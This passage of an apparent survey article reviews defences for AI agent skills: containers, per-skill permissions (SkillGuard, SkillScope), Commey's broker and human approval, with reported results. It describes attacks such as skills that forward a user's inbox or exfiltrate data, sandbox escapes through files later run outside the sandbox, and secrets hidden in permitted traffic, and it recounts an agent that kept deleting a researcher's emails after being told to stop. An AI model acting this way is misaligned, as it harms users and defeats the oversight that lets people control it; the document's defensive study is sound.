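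Users may weaken the container's settings to make a skill work. OpenClaw's default container image doesn't include Node, which runs JavaScript programs. A user whose skill needs Node can build a custom image or install it with a setup command. The setup command needs network access, a writable system and administrator rights inside the container, so the user has to turn off three protections. These changes apply to the whole container, so they probably remain in effect when the skill runs.

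*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) draws on 162 security-related Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw. One post described an installation with an exposed Gateway, no sandbox, plaintext credentials and poor logging. The posts can't show how common such installations are. Commenters' 543 suggestions included isolation, network limits and human approval, but popular suggestions aren't necessarily effective.

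### Permissions for each skill

A container limits the agent as a whole, so every skill in it has the same access. A skill's header can include a list of tools, which *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) calls a "permission-shaped field", but the skill can still reach whatever the agent can.

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun et al., 2026) adapts Android's app permissions to skills. A manifest file lists what each skill may do, such as read files or send data to a website. Before the agent uses a tool, SkillGuard checks the action against the permissions for that session. For a shell command, a second agent first works out what the command and its scripts need. In one test, someone had added a "backup" step to a skill for Word documents. SkillGuard blocked the step because its script sends data to a website, which the manifest didn't allow.

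In tests on altered versions of 50 skills in Codex, Gemini CLI and Claude Code, SkillGuard cut the number of successful attacks roughly in half. Each type of attack had 150 runs. SkillGuard reduced successful attacks from 53 to 31 (35.3% to 20.7%) when the malicious instruction blended in with the skill, and from 55 to 27 (36.7% to 18.0%) when the instruction was obvious.

The agents completed 100 of 124 legitimate tasks with SkillGuard and 108 without it. Codex accounted for the whole difference, completing 32 tasks with SkillGuard and 40 without it. SkillGuard also used about 25% more tokens on average.

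The researchers wrote the manifests using the clean version of each skill. The test therefore resembles an attack in which someone alters a good skill but leaves its manifest alone. The author of a new malicious skill could request every permission it needs, and the user or marketplace would have to notice that the list was too long. On the other hand, the test automatically approved every permission request that a manifest allowed, whereas a real user might have refused some.

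Permissions also can't separate proper use from misuse of the same access. In one test, an e-mail skill told the agent to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address "for monitoring". Forwarding needs the same permissions as sending an ordinary e-mail, so SkillGuard had no basis for blocking it.

Narrower rules can reduce the damage. NanoClaw gives the example of an agent that may use a mailbox but delete only three messages an hour. That caps deletions at 72 a day, which gives the user time to notice. A similar limit on forwarding would help less, because an attacker may need only one message with a password-reset link. It would be safer to restrict forwarding to a list of permitted recipients or to let the agent only write drafts.

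Permissions could also depend on what the user has just asked for. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, define an action $a$, such as reading sensitive data or running a command, as over-privileged for a request $p$ if the request doesn't authorize it or the task can succeed without it:

$$\text{OverPriv}(a,p) = \neg\,\text{Auth}(a,p)\ \lor\ \text{Unnec}(a,p)$$

SkillScope looks for actions that a skill's task doesn't require. One example is a skill that graphs the user's working sessions but also sends the report to an outside Telegram account and collects the user's command history. To test whether an action is necessary, SkillScope removes it and runs the task again. It found over-privileged actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills (9.6%). Many of these actions may come from careless design.

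SkillScope then rewrites the skill so that such an action runs only when the task calls for it. This reduced over-privileged actions by 88.56%, and all the tested tasks still succeeded. The reduction isn't comparable with SkillGuard's results, because it counts actions that SkillScope had already identified, not successful attacks. If the condition is written as a sentence in the skill, the restriction presumably also depends on the model obeying that sentence.

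### Tests of sandboxes

None of these studies ran real malicious skills from a marketplace with and without a container, a credential gateway, or short-lived tokens and compared the damage. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) has a suitable test design for MCP servers. It runs the same attack on a planted credential file with and without a sandbox, and checks that legitimate requests still work.

The closest results come from *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026), which tested 74 attacks on the assumption that an attacker already controlled a coding agent completely. The attacks exploited the difference between what a safety check approves and what the computer then uses. For example, a file in the project folder may be a link to a file elsewhere, so a user who approves a change to the first unknowingly changes the second.

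| Protection | Successful attacks, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 66 |
| The same list and a sandbox for commands | 56 |
| Commey's broker | 2 |

An ordinary command sandbox therefore stopped only ten more attacks than the list alone. In Commey's design, the agent can't open files or connections itself and must ask a separate program, the broker. The broker works out which file, program or address a request actually refers to, then decides how to handle it. It held another 14 attacks for a person to review. The two successful attacks hid a secret in traffic to a permitted address, much like those in Singh and Srinivasa's experiment.

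Commey designed both the broker and the attacks, so the broker would probably do worse against someone else's attacks. The ordinary sandbox's poor result may not apply to malicious skills, since a simple credential stealer doesn't need attacks like Commey's. But a malicious skill could use some of the escapes Commey describes. For example, an agent in a sandbox can leave a file in the project folder that the user's code editor later runs outside the sandbox.

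The broker allowed 43 of 46 ordinary operations but only 4 of 7 complete workflows. A single blocked step can stop a long task, so the share of permitted operations understates how much the broker disrupts work. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about skills that need broad access to files or the network. It proposes matching the strictness of the sandbox to what each skill declares, which again depends on the declaration being truthful.

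### Approval by a person

Risky steps can also require the user's approval. The request has to come from software that blocks the action until the user answers, because an agent may ignore an instruction to ask first. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and ignored her instruction to stop.

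Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

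Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Both the tester and auto mode let the command through in 110 cases. Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because the code wasn't theirs. Still, the testers refused so few commands (5%) that human approval can't be the main protection in a long session.

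People may judge an agent's requests better when they understand them. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task. One group reviewed each action, while another first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The rules reduced the average number of approval requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group that set them blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity.

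The group with rules chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so most decisions still came up during the task. At four rules each, the group had 35 members, who faced 245 unwanted actions in total. They blocked about 40% and let through 148, including 133 that a person had approved. The group that approved every action must have blocked about 60%, far more than Anthropic's testers did. Much of the difference may be because Yan's sessions were short and involved familiar actions such as payments and e-mails.

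Requests to run a command are harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the agent's actions went through automatically, for example because the user had turned off all requests. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

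Fewer and clearer requests would probably work better. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests, though they may often reject plans for reasons unrelated to security. A user could let the agent work freely inside a container and have it ask only before it sends data to a new recipient, spends money or deletes something outside its folder.

Claude Code has a similar mode that runs sandboxed commands without asking and uses the normal permission requests for commands that can't run in the sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because users have to configure each new capability. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it, according to its documentation. A company that relies on the sandbox should change this setting so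 that Claude Code stops instead.
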